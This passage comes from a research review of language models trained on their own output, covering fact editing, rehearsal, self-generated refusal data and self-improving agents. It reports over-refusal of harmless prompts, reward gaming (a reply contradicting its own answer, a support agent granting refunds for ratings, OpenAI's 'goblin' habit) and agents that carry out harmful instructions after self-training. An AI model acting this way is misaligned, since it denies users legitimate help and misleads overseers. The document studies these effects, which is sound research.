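Fixing the seed protects the seed, but not everything the model infers from it. Suppose the developer hasn't heard about the move and enters a different correction, which is true: "Carmen Montenegro has signed with Alba Press."

1. The model lists consequences. One is "Carmen Montenegro's publisher is in Madrid", which combines the new fact with an outdated belief.
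2. The method discards consequences that are inconsistent with the seed. The seed doesn't mention a city, so this one stays.
3. An optional double-check asks the model whether the seed implies the consequence. The same outdated belief makes "yes" a likely answer.
4. The model trains on the consequence as though it were part of the verified correction.

Before the edit, the model had one piece of outdated information, about Alba Press. It has now also trained on a direct statement about Montenegro. If the developer later corrects the publisher's address, the model may still give Madrid as the location of Montenegro's publisher. This hypothetical case is a small example of entrenchment that began with a correct edit, and the editing rule that Akyürek and colleagues describe would allow it.

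*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "deduction anchor" for the old beliefs that an edit takes for granted. The anchor and the edit together determine which other beliefs should change and which should stay. Here the anchor includes "Alba Press is in Madrid", which is the source of the error.

Choosing the anchor is difficult even when every old belief was true. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, either the tower is now in Japan or Tokyo is now in France. Liu and colleagues prove that two simple policies lead to contradictions for edits of this kind. One assumes no old beliefs, and the other assumes every old belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict.

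They propose describing the event behind the change instead of stating only the new fact. For example, "Alba Press, which moved to Lisbon last year, has signed Carmen Montenegro" would prevent the false inference about Madrid. The model then writes questions about the event and answers them with the description in its context, answering "I don't know" when the description doesn't determine the answer. Finally, the model is trained to recite the description before answering.

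After 100 simultaneous edits using self-written questions, Llama 2 (7B) scored 0.517 on related questions. The score is an automatic measure of consistency with the events, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.356 and a model trained directly on the event descriptions scored 0.322, so the self-written questions clearly helped. However, an event description protects against outdated beliefs only if it mentions the relevant change, and its author may not know which old beliefs the model will draw on.

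### EtCon: verified answers after the model's own reasoning

In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the model a question with its new answer and have it write step-by-step reasoning that leads to that answer. The method then overwrites the model's final answer, where an error would matter most, with the verified outside fact. It discards and regenerates samples whose original answer clearly disagreed with that fact. Training on the resulting samples changes only a few layers, and a limit on each update keeps the model close to its previous behaviour.

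A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times and receives rewards for a correct final answer (weight 0.70), no extraneous text (0.15), reasoning that agrees with the answer (0.10) and the right format (0.05). On COUNTERFACT, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, the first stage raised Llama 3's success rate only from 0.6% to 3.3%. The full method reached 67.1%, and 53.4% on reworded questions. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from rewarding the verified answer. On another benchmark, however, the second stage achieved little when applied to an unedited model.

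Overwriting the answer guarantees a correct target, but the reasoning may not support it. A reply that reasons towards the old fact and ends with the new one would lose only the consistency reward and still earn 0.90 out of 1. Li and colleagues show an example of this failure when they leave that reward out. One edit was meant to make the football coach Fernando Santos a US citizen. The model reasoned that Santos was Portuguese, answered "United States of America" and then added a correction back to Portugal. The old belief is true here because the benchmark's edits are false, but an outdated belief could persist in the same way.

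Removing the consistency reward lowered the success rate from 67.1% to 51.6%. The evaluation may still pass some reasoning that contradicts a clean final answer, because the judge model is instructed to extract the last marked answer.

The edits carried over only partly to questions that require several steps. On MQuAKE, a benchmark for such questions, the edited model correctly answered 54.1% of direct questions about the changed facts, but only 24.2% of questions that needed two steps. Deductive Closure Training might train a model on uncertain consequences of an edit. EtCon avoids this, but it also leaves many valid consequences untrained. On another benchmark, the success rate fell as edits accumulated, from 73.5% after 1,000 successive edits to 58.2% after 3,000.

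### Rehearsal data that preserve the old model

Fine-tuning on a narrow task often damages a model's other abilities. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, reduced this damage by having the model write 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, on no set topic, before fine-tuning. They then mixed these pairs with 10,000 examples of the new tasks. Across five models, five general benchmarks and two kinds of fine-tuning, this method gave the best result in 40 of 50 comparisons.

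The results for Llama 3 (8B) were typical. Low-rank fine-tuning on the new tasks alone lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 75.8% to 65.6%. Accuracy fell only to 70.1% with an existing collection of dialogues added to the training data, and to 74.2% with the model's own dialogues added.

The reason follows from the loss. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities and p those of the model in training. If the rehearsal data are plain samples from the original model, their average loss is

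−Σ p₀(y) log p(y) = constant + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

This is smallest when the new model behaves exactly like the old one. At the start of training, the rehearsal data have no effect on average, as with any unfiltered samples from the current model. Once the new tasks begin to change the model, the rehearsal data pull it back toward its old behavior. The formula doesn't distinguish skills worth keeping from mistakes or biases.

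The pull is clearest where the two datasets disagree. Suppose the new data give a person's corrected address 50 times and the rehearsal data repeat the old address 10 times. A model that fits both perfectly would still give the old address in one answer out of six. Removing those 10 examples would end the direct conflict, but the experiments suggest that rehearsal also preserves behaviour the rehearsal data don't cover. When Sun and colleagues deleted every dialogue involving mathematics, logic or code, accuracy on school mathematics was still 73.7%.

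They attribute much of this to style, because unfamiliar phrasing in new data causes large, unnecessary changes to the weights, and text in the model's own style counteracts them. The result depended heavily on which model wrote the rehearsal text. Dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B left Llama 3 at 62.4% on the same test, worse than with no rehearsal, and those from the much larger Llama 3 (70B) left it at 72.8%. Subliminal learning is another possible route for unwanted traits, since it also works best between copies of the same model.

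Rehearsal may not block a correction that has enough clear examples. Sun and colleagues' models still learned the new tasks, and scored best or joint best on them in 8 of 10 comparisons. The greater risk is that rehearsal preserves behaviour the developer expects to change as a side effect, such as a habit of accepting false premises, which the correction data seldom address.

Sun and colleagues warn that rehearsal may amplify inaccuracies, unsafe content and biases from the original model, but they tested only abilities that a developer would want to keep. In the closest result from the unlearning experiments, Xie and colleagues' retain module brought back part of the toxicity they had removed, though that module used ordinary data. A direct test would start with a model that has a known bad habit and train three identical copies on the same correction. One copy would rehearse its own dialogues,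 another would rehearse dialogues that people had checked, and the third would have no rehearsal. If the habit survived more often in the first copy than in the second, and both kept their other skills equally well, self-written rehearsal would be the likely cause.

### Repeated self-training without new information

Rehearsal uses the model's own text once, alongside new data. When Nakamura and colleagues trained OLMo-2 only on its own text for several rounds, old skills weakened, and no setting raised the average benchmark score. The "mixed outcomes" in their title refer to earlier studies, some of which reported self-improvement and others collapse.

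In one experiment, the model began writing from an empty prompt, or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original training corpus. Over three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 1.3 points with the empty prompt, 1.5 with 3 tokens and 0.9 with 64. The 64-token opening reduced the drop only slightly.

GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with the original corpus. When the text was generated from an empty prompt, GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's text in 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third. When the prompt was 64 tokens of real text, the share fell only from 19.1% to 12.9%. The smaller model's scores fell most on factual questions (from 29.0 to 26.0), and the 13-billion-parameter model's scores fell most on a reading test that involves arithmetic (from 49.6 to 46.9).

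These results are consistent with SEAL's success, because SEAL supplies a new passage each time and uses verified answers to select self-edits, while the OLMo-2 loop had neither. The gain on CREAK is harder to reconcile with them, since the model supplied all the statements and labels. But people designed the prompts and the consistency rule, and the test was much narrower. Majority-vote training also showed that a model can improve for a while without outside answers, so the OLMo-2 study is best read as evidence against unguided repetition.

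### How self-written corrections could remove expressions of doubt

A correction written by a model that was given the answer can teach the model trained on it to sound more certain than it should. EtCon's prompt, for example, gives the model the new answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The sample response includes the phrase "Based on the most recent information", although the model hasn't looked anything up. Training on such text rewards confident reasoning, but the trained model won't be given the answer when a user asks something new.

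Self-distillation with privileged context has the same problem. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 new questions correctly and expresses doubt in 40 replies, 30 of which are wrong. The other 10 wrong answers are confident mistakes. Its teacher expresses doubt in only 2% of replies because it can see the answers. If the model, as the student, adopts that rate but its accuracy on new questions stays at 60%, it will make at least 38 confident mistakes. An evaluation that counts only correct answers would show no change.

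Rehearsal data could contribute too. Sun and colleagues generate text with a common setting that samples only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the total probability. If the model would begin an answer with "I'm" (as in "I'm not sure") 5% of the time and with one other word 95% of the time, none of the rehearsal examples for that question would contain the doubtful opening.

Liu and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the training targets taught the model to use the phrase, but not when to use it. After their event-based edits, the model recognised only 32% of the questions that the event left open, and when it said "I don't know", the question was open only 30% of the time. To detect this problem, a developer could give the model new questions before and after a correction and count how often it expresses doubt when it is right and when it is wrong.

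## Experiments on self-generated refusals and the refusal boundary

Anyone can check a corrected fact against an outside source, but whether a model should refuse a request depends on a policy that someone has to choose. Harmless requests can also look like harmful ones. A model trained to refuse questions about killing may refuse "How to kill a python process", which is a question about software. Experiments on refusals therefore need to measure both how often the model gives unsafe replies to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Researchers commonly measure the latter with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts containing words or topics associated with harm.

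### The ThinkSafe recipe

Training a model to reason better can weaken its refusals. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, restored them with text that the model wrote itself:

1. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful request with an instruction in front: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The same copy answers harmless requests without the instruction.
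3. A guard model, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe, discards the unsafe ones. The main experiments used Llama-Guard-3.
4. The model trains on the remaining replies, paired with the requests alone.

The refusal instruction is essential. In a version without it, the model answered each request five times, and the researchers kept the request only if all five replies were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept, compared with 77% for one it handles safely 95% of the time, so the training data consist mainly of requests the model already handled well. For Qwen3-8B, the average of three unsafe-reply rates and the XSTest refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training without the instruction and 4.5% after ThinkSafe.

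ThinkSafe reduced the same model's unsafe replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 35.05% to 9.14%. The model's refusals on XSTest increased only from 0.40% to 1.20%, or from one prompt to three. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1% to 78.4%.

Lee and colleagues also proved that filtering the model's own replies changes the targets as little as possible. Let p₀ be the model's original distribution of replies, α the share that the guard accepts, and p₀⁺ the distribution of accepted replies. For any other distribution r that contains only accepted replies,

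KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

The last term is zero only when r equals p₀⁺, which is the target ThinkSafe uses for harmless requests. For harmful requests, the instruction changes the distribution, so the result holds only approximately. The result also applies only to the targets, not to how refusals spread to other prompts once training begins.

The guard checks whether a reply is safe, so it lets needless refusals through. An earlier worked example showed how such a filter could raise the refusal rate round after round. That effect is negligible here, because the guard discarded only 0.74% of Qwen3-8B's replies to harmless requests. Even if all of those were proper answers, the odds of refusal would grow by a factor of about 1.007. A larger rise in over-refusal would need another cause, most likely that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble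 them.

### A boundary inside politics

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) adapted the recipe to a boundary within a single topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same events. Llama-Guard-3 cannot make this distinction because its elections category covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so they used another guard model, WildGuard, to check whether each reply was a refusal.

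The researchers generated about 40,000 harmful prompts by breaking political subtopics into specific points, then writing requests in the voices of 38 personas. They instructed the model to refuse each prompt and gave it one attempt. For 8,009 prompts (19.88%), that attempt produced no accepted refusal, and the pipeline silently dropped them. In all but one of these cases, WildGuard classified the response as a non-refusal.

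ThinkSafe lost only 0.16% of its harmful prompts with the same model. Its guard accepted any safe reply, refusal or not, and its prompts covered general harms that Qwen3-8B had probably learned to recognise in earlier safety training. Political persuasion was a less familiar reason to refuse, and before training the model refused just 9.47% of the political test prompts. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, ThinkSafe lost 12.86% of its harmful prompts.

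### Why the dropped prompts may be the hardest

If a model answers a prompt even when told to refuse, it probably has a strong tendency to comply with that prompt. Suppose the model, when instructed to refuse, does so 95% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest, the difficult ones. One attempt per prompt then fails on 20% of all prompts, about the rate in the study. The difficult prompts make up 20% of the original pool and 80% of the dropped prompts, but only 5% of those left for training. A developer who tests the model on prompts that passed the same check would not notice the gap.

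López-Ávila and colleagues retried the prompts that had failed to produce a refusal, first with the same instruction and then with a stronger one. This left 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal. A second method, which they call Graft, attaches a neutral refusal from another prompt to each failed one. Grafting takes little compute, but it repeats a limited set of refusals unrelated to the request.

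The retries do not show that the dropped prompts were hard. If every prompt had the same 19.88% chance of failing, four independent attempts would leave 0.16% of them still failing, close to the actual figure. But the later attempts used a stronger instruction, which may have overcome real difficulty, and the researchers did not record how many prompts each stage recovered. A more direct test would compare the untrained model's refusal rates on the dropped and retained prompts, without any instruction.

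A developer can also check the instruction before training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the "teacher flip rate", which is how often an instruction turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. It ranged from 9% to 78% across three instructions and three models. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer unsafe replies after training, with no corresponding rise in over-refusal. A low flip rate could indicate that many prompts will be filtered out, although these experiments used self-distillation without a filter.

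### Separating refusal training from filling the gap

In the clearest and most lopsided result from the political study, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts after four epochs of training on refusals completed by retries, and it gave almost no unsafe replies on three general safety tests. But it also refused 185 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, up from five. The table shows this run alongside some later results. The third and fourth rows are averages of two training runs with different random seeds.

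| Training data | Epochs | Political refusals | Unsafe replies | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.47% | 26.26% | 2.00% |
| Refusals completed by retries | 4 | 84.75% | 0.14% | 74.00% |
| Refusals completed by retries | 12 | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals and the model's own harmless answers | 12 | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Grafted refusals and external harmless answers | 12 | 79.5% | 18.5% | 13.2% |

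The runs in the second and third rows had no examples of requests the model should answer. When the researchers added harmless questions with answers, the model still refused most harmful political prompts, but its rate of unsafe replies on the general tests returned to around 20%. Much of the apparent improvement in general safety had therefore come from the model refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

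It is unclear whether filling the gap caused the over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues plot the results of refusal-only training on single attempts but don't print the scores, so there is no exact figure to compare with the 74%. They do report XSTest refusals after four epochs for single-attempt and grafted data, each combined with two kinds of harmless answers.

| Refusal data | With external harmless answers | With the model's own harmless answers |
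|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 15.20% | 5.20% |
| Gap filled by grafting | 25.20% | 4.40% |

With external answers, filling the gap raised refusals by ten percentage points (25 prompts). With the model's own answers, it lowered them by two prompts. Elsewhere in the study, changing only the random seed moved XSTest refusals by up to eight points, so even the larger difference is weak evidence. All four figures are far below 74%, which makes the lack of harmless examples a much more likely cause of the extreme over-refusal than the filled gap. Still, grafted refusals differ from those obtained by retries, and settling the question would require a single-attempt run without harmless data, repeated with several seeds.

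### When the model's own answers help

The second table is also good evidence for self-authored targets. The external answers came from SafeChain, a dataset written by a larger model. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced them with Qwen3-8B's own answers to nearly the same prompts, XSTest refusals fell from 38 to 13 in the single-attempt run and from 63 to 11 in the grafted run. Unsafe replies increased modestly.

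The training loss may explain this. For harmless examples, it compares the new model's token probabilities with the original model's, whoever wrote the text. The original model's probabilities are therefore the target in both conditions, and only the text used for the comparison differs. Using the model's own answers protects its behaviour in contexts it normally reaches, including the opening words where it might otherwise begin a refusal. Text from another model may contain passages it would rarely write.

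WildGuard checked the model's own answers for refusals but not the external ones, so the two sets differed in filtering as well as source. In a separate experiment, adding this check to self-written political answers brought no significant further improvement. This suggests that the source of the text explains the difference in results, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

Like the dropped harmful prompts, harmless prompts that the model refuses by mistake never reach the training data, because the check keeps a harmless prompt only if the model answers it. The loss was tiny here, with 4,954 of about 5,000 prompts remaining. It would matter more for a model that already over-refuses, because the missing prompts would be the ones on which it most needed correction.

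### Testing both sides of the boundary

XSTest covers many subjects and may miss a shift in the refusal boundary within one of them. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore generated pairs of prompts, each pair on a single topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The other asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

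One experiment tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs of harmful and harmless prompts after adding the harmless halves of other pairs to the single-attempt training data. After four epochs, refusals of harmless prompts had fallen from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

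In a matched comparison after 12 epochs, adding harmless halves mostly reduced refusals of harmless paired prompts. Qwen3-8B's refusals of these prompts fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still refused 28.7% of harmless paired prompts, down from 82.0%, while its refusals of harmful ones fell from 85.3% to 81.0%.

A model can therefore score well on XSTest and still have a badly placed refusal boundary. The model trained on single-attempt refusals and its own general answers refused only 3.0% of XSTest prompts after 12 epochs, but 31.0% of the harmless political prompts.

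The paired test also has weaknesses. The same kind of generator wrote the training and test pairs, and the researchers had not completed a search for near-duplicates between them. WildGuard both selected the refusals for training and counted refusals in the test, so its mistakes could affect both. The policy is also debatable, because condemning a government agency is ordinary political speech in many settings. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

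### Why ThinkSafe reported so little over-refusal

The gap between 1.20% and 74% on XSTest comes mostly from differences in training data. ThinkSafe's data included the model's own answers to harmless requests, whereas the political run that scored 74% used only refusals. When the political runs included such answers, the figure fell to about 5%. ThinkSafe also trained on general harms for three epochs, while the political runs covered a single topic where harmful and harmless requests share most of their vocabulary.

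The choice of test also matters. Fu and colleagues reproduced ThinkSafe but updated all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. They measured refusals on XSTest and on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which also contains disguised harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest, before and after | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.20% → 5.07% | 0.20% → 24.44% |
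| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40% → 1.60% | 0.00% → 7.62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.10% → 1.33% | 0.50% → 14.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.80% → 0.80% | 0.50% → 26.98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.10% → 1.33% | 0.50% → 14.60% |

XSTest scores barely changed, even where the model began refusing a quarter of the other harmless prompts. ThinkSafe's low over-refusal therefore holds for some kinds of harmless prompt but not others. Full fine-tuning may have made refusals spread further to harmless prompts, since it also cut unsafe replies much more than the original experiment did. The original study has no scores on these harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from full fine-tuning.

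Another reproduction, in *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect. All three models refused 1.60% of XSTest prompts, and they refused between 3.64% and 6.80% of prompts in OKTest, a different set of harmless prompts. Models trained with STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples written with a larger model's help, refused 16.0% to 34.4% of XSTest prompts. Self-authored data may explain the gap, but the two methods also differ in how much harmless data they use, since STAR-1's examples come from collections of harmful requests.

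External data can also produce the opposite result. In the reproduction by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B trained on SafeChain's external replies refused only 0.63% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. But it also gave unsafe replies to 34.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.1% after ThinkSafe.

Self-distillation doesn't reliably fix the boundary either. Fu and colleagues' version tells the teacher to refuse harmful prompts and to be helpful on harmless ones. With this method, Qwen3-8B refused 11.27% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 14.92% under ThinkSafe, but Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.79%, compared with 7.62%. Liu and colleagues found that the teacher becomes less able to steer a reply back to safety as the student's unsafe text gets longer, like the weak teacher in the unlearning experiments, whose objections appeared only at the start.

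### How refusals spread to harmless requests

When a model trains on a refusal, other prompts change too, because they use the same weights. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced this spread by comparing the gradients that different prompts produce. If a reply can only be a refusal or an answer, one training step on a harmful prompt x changes the refusal score of another prompt x′ by about

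η × K(x′, x) × (1 − p(x))

where η is the step size, p(x) is the current probability of refusing x, and K(x′, x) is the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. If the overlap with a harmless prompt is 80% as large as the harmful prompt's overlap with itself, the harmless prompt receives 80% of the push towards refusal.

Lu and colleagues measured a large overlap between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The overlap stayed large throughout training, and refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. To address this, they add a stage before refusal training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, and they report that it reduces over-refusal with little loss of safety.

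The dropped prompts are requests that the model hardly ever refuses, for which the formula's factor 1 − p(x) is largest. Restoring them therefore adds some of the strongest pushes towards refusal, and part of each push carries over to similar harmless requests. This could explain why grafting increased over-refusal when the harmless answers came from another model, though nobody has tested that explanation.

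Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the spread of refusals in terms of wording. Their example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception is harmful, but the phrase "Can you help me" and the ideas of making a video and endorsing a product are not. Training a model to refuse this request can make it associate these harmless features, which the researchers call refusal triggers, with refusal too.

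GPT-4o isolated the triggers by removing the harmful intent from each training request and keeping everything else. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with ordinary harmless examples added to the training data, it still refused 71.37%. That last figure fell to 45.38% when GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be much less like the originals. In a related experiment, the harmless questions that Llama 2 refused were also closer to the triggers in its hidden states than those it answered.

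This suggests that harmless training data should resemble the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues compared 248 examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the results for the same Llama 3 model. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that models often refuse, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful prompts.

| Harmless training data | Refusals on school mathematics | Refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused |
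|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
| Alpaca | 95.75% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| Trigger-matched | 0.99% | 59.21% | 7.95% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but made the model somewhat less safe. They did not restore the original boundary, since the model still refused more than half of the hard harmless prompts. The Alpaca run may also be an unusually poor comparison. Lu and colleagues combined a similar amount of Alpaca data with 1,000 refusals and saw refusal rates somewhat above 20% on harmless prompts that sounded harmful, far below the Alpaca run's 96% on school mathematics.

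A second test provides better evidence that similarity matters. Xue and colleagues built harmless training data from progressively looser rewrites of the triggers. Refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, rose from 21.11% with the original triggers to 54.56% and then 60.34%. These figures are approximate because the test counted refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the differences are large.

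The harmless prompts in the political study's pairs work in much the same way, because each shares its topic with a harmful prompt but asks for something different. That may be why they corrected the refusal boundary within politics and left XSTest results unchanged.

A model could write trigger-matched examples for itself, but filtering them would need care. Xue and colleagues keep a cleaned-up request only if GPT-4o will answer it. If the model in training did the filtering, it would reject the harmless requests it already refuses, which are the examples it most needs.

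## Observations of systems that already learn from their own output

Some systems train on their own output to get better at programming or using a computer, and nobody intends this training to change what they refuse to do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests several such systems for side effects. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways.

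### Safety scores after self-training

In Absolute-Zero, a single model trains without outside examples by inventing coding problems and solving them. The system runs the code to check both the problems and the solutions, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from. In AgentGen, a model generates simulated environments and planning tasks, and an agent trains on attempts at those tasks. SEAgent learns to operate desktop software through exercises that get harder as it improves.

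Shao and colleagues compared the published Absolute-Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The first three benchmarks in the table contain harmful requests, and their figures are the share of replies that a judge model rated safe. RedCode-Gen contains requests for malicious code, and its figures are the share refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
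|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, such as the smaller base model's loss of eight safe replies out of 300 on HEx-PHI, but not the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 prompts. The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

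The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate declined gradually, so a single faulty update is unlikely to be the cause.

AgentGen's model, which started from Llama 3.1 (70B), also became less safe on a benchmark for agents. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after self-training, up from 39.5%. Its rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. These category figures are rough, because SEAgent's test had only 140 cases in ten categories and the percentages imply that the number of scored cases differed before and after self-training.

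Some of SEAgent's increase in completed unsafe tasks may reflect greater skill, since completing them requires operating the software competently. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But a judge model also flagged unsafe intentions more often in most categories, and the researchers report that the trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original had refused.

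### Possible causes of the decline

Confirmation bias can't fully explain the Absolute-Zero result. Running the code catches most wrong answers, and any that got through would mainly teach the model bad programming. The researchers also examined the problems and solutions and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content.

An alternative explanation is that the model forgot its earlier safety training. The self-written problems gave it no practice at refusing, and the reward depended only on coding, so an update could weaken refusals without lowering the reward. Shao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training. If that happened here, the decline might have been just as large with coding problems written by people.

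Forgetting is a less clear explanation for the two base models' results. Developers usually release a base model before training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so these two may have had little safety training to forget. Some of their initial replies may also have been scored as safe only because they were useless. Self-training made the models more capable (the smaller coding model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 72.6%), and a more capable model can give harmful replies where it used to give useless ones, even if it refuses just as often.

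RedCode-Gen helps separate the two effects because its judge counts only clear refusals and scores irrelevant or broken code differently. Skill alone therefore can't explain the drop from 50 refusals to one. The drop could still reflect a fairly narrow habit, since a model that has just practised thousands of coding problems may respond with code to anything that looks like one.

Another experiment tested whether the training method mattered. Shao and colleagues collected all the correctly solved problems from a run of Absolute-Zero and fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the solutions. Imitation lowered the model's safe rate from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than with reinforcement learning, which lowered it to 63.5%. The researchers suggest that the pressure to improve at the task may be a root cause of the decline.

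Many unlearning and correction methods also train a model to imitate its own replies, so the model may refuse less often afterwards even if every replacement answer is correct.

But both versions trained on the model's own data, and no control used the same amount of external data, so the study can't show whether having the model write its own data contributed to the decline. As with unlearning, a suitable control would change only who wrote the solutions. Another copy of the model could train on problems chosen by people, since the model's choice of what to practise might matter more than its answers.

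Training the smaller base model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe replies from an outside dataset raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe replies it had lost. The original model did not get the same training, so it is unclear whether this restored the old behaviour or would have made any model safer.

In Absolute-Zero, the refusal boundary shifted unintentionally towards fewer refusals, the opposite direction from over-refusal. This is not an example of entrenchment, because an existing behaviour became rarer.

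### Fewer refusals without training

The study's best-known figure comes from a different mechanism. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its prompt, the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 54.4% of the malicious requests from RedCode-Gen, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

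The model's weights did not change, so this isn't forgetting in the sense used for Absolute-Zero. Deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour. Telling the model to treat its notes as reference material and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, and the agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

The notes may have made the model treat every request as another programming job. The study doesn't include a control prompt with equally long coding advice written by people, so it's unclear whether it mattered that the agent wrote the notes itself.

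Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent's safety was stable until about the 60th round of conversations. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The agent had generalised from a favourable result, much as a training loop does when a filter accepts the wrong answer.

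### Developers' own accounts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through the company's commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Later models used such creatures in metaphors even more often.

OpenAI traced much of the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

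This explains the habit in Nerdy replies, but not why it appeared elsewhere. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common, the model's outputs become examples for fine-tuning, and training on these examples makes the words more common again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a similar overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

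The evidence is strongest for the first step. The reward comparison shows that a filter pushed the model towards a style nobody had asked for, as the theory of filtered self-training predicts. The evidence that reused outputs amplified the habit is more circumstantial. Measuring their contribution would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include the reused outputs, and OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison.

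The later history is consistent with both parts of the loop. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to instruct Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

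Employees and users noticed goblins because the word is rare and a simple search can count it. If a model became slightly more likely to guess a birthplace, or slightly less likely to discuss politics, the change would be much harder to detect because no single word marks it.

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution, a document setting out values for its Claude models, directly in training. This includes producing synthetic data (text written by a model) and ranking responses. Where Claude does the writing or ranking, it produces its own training targets, but people wrote the constitution that guides them.

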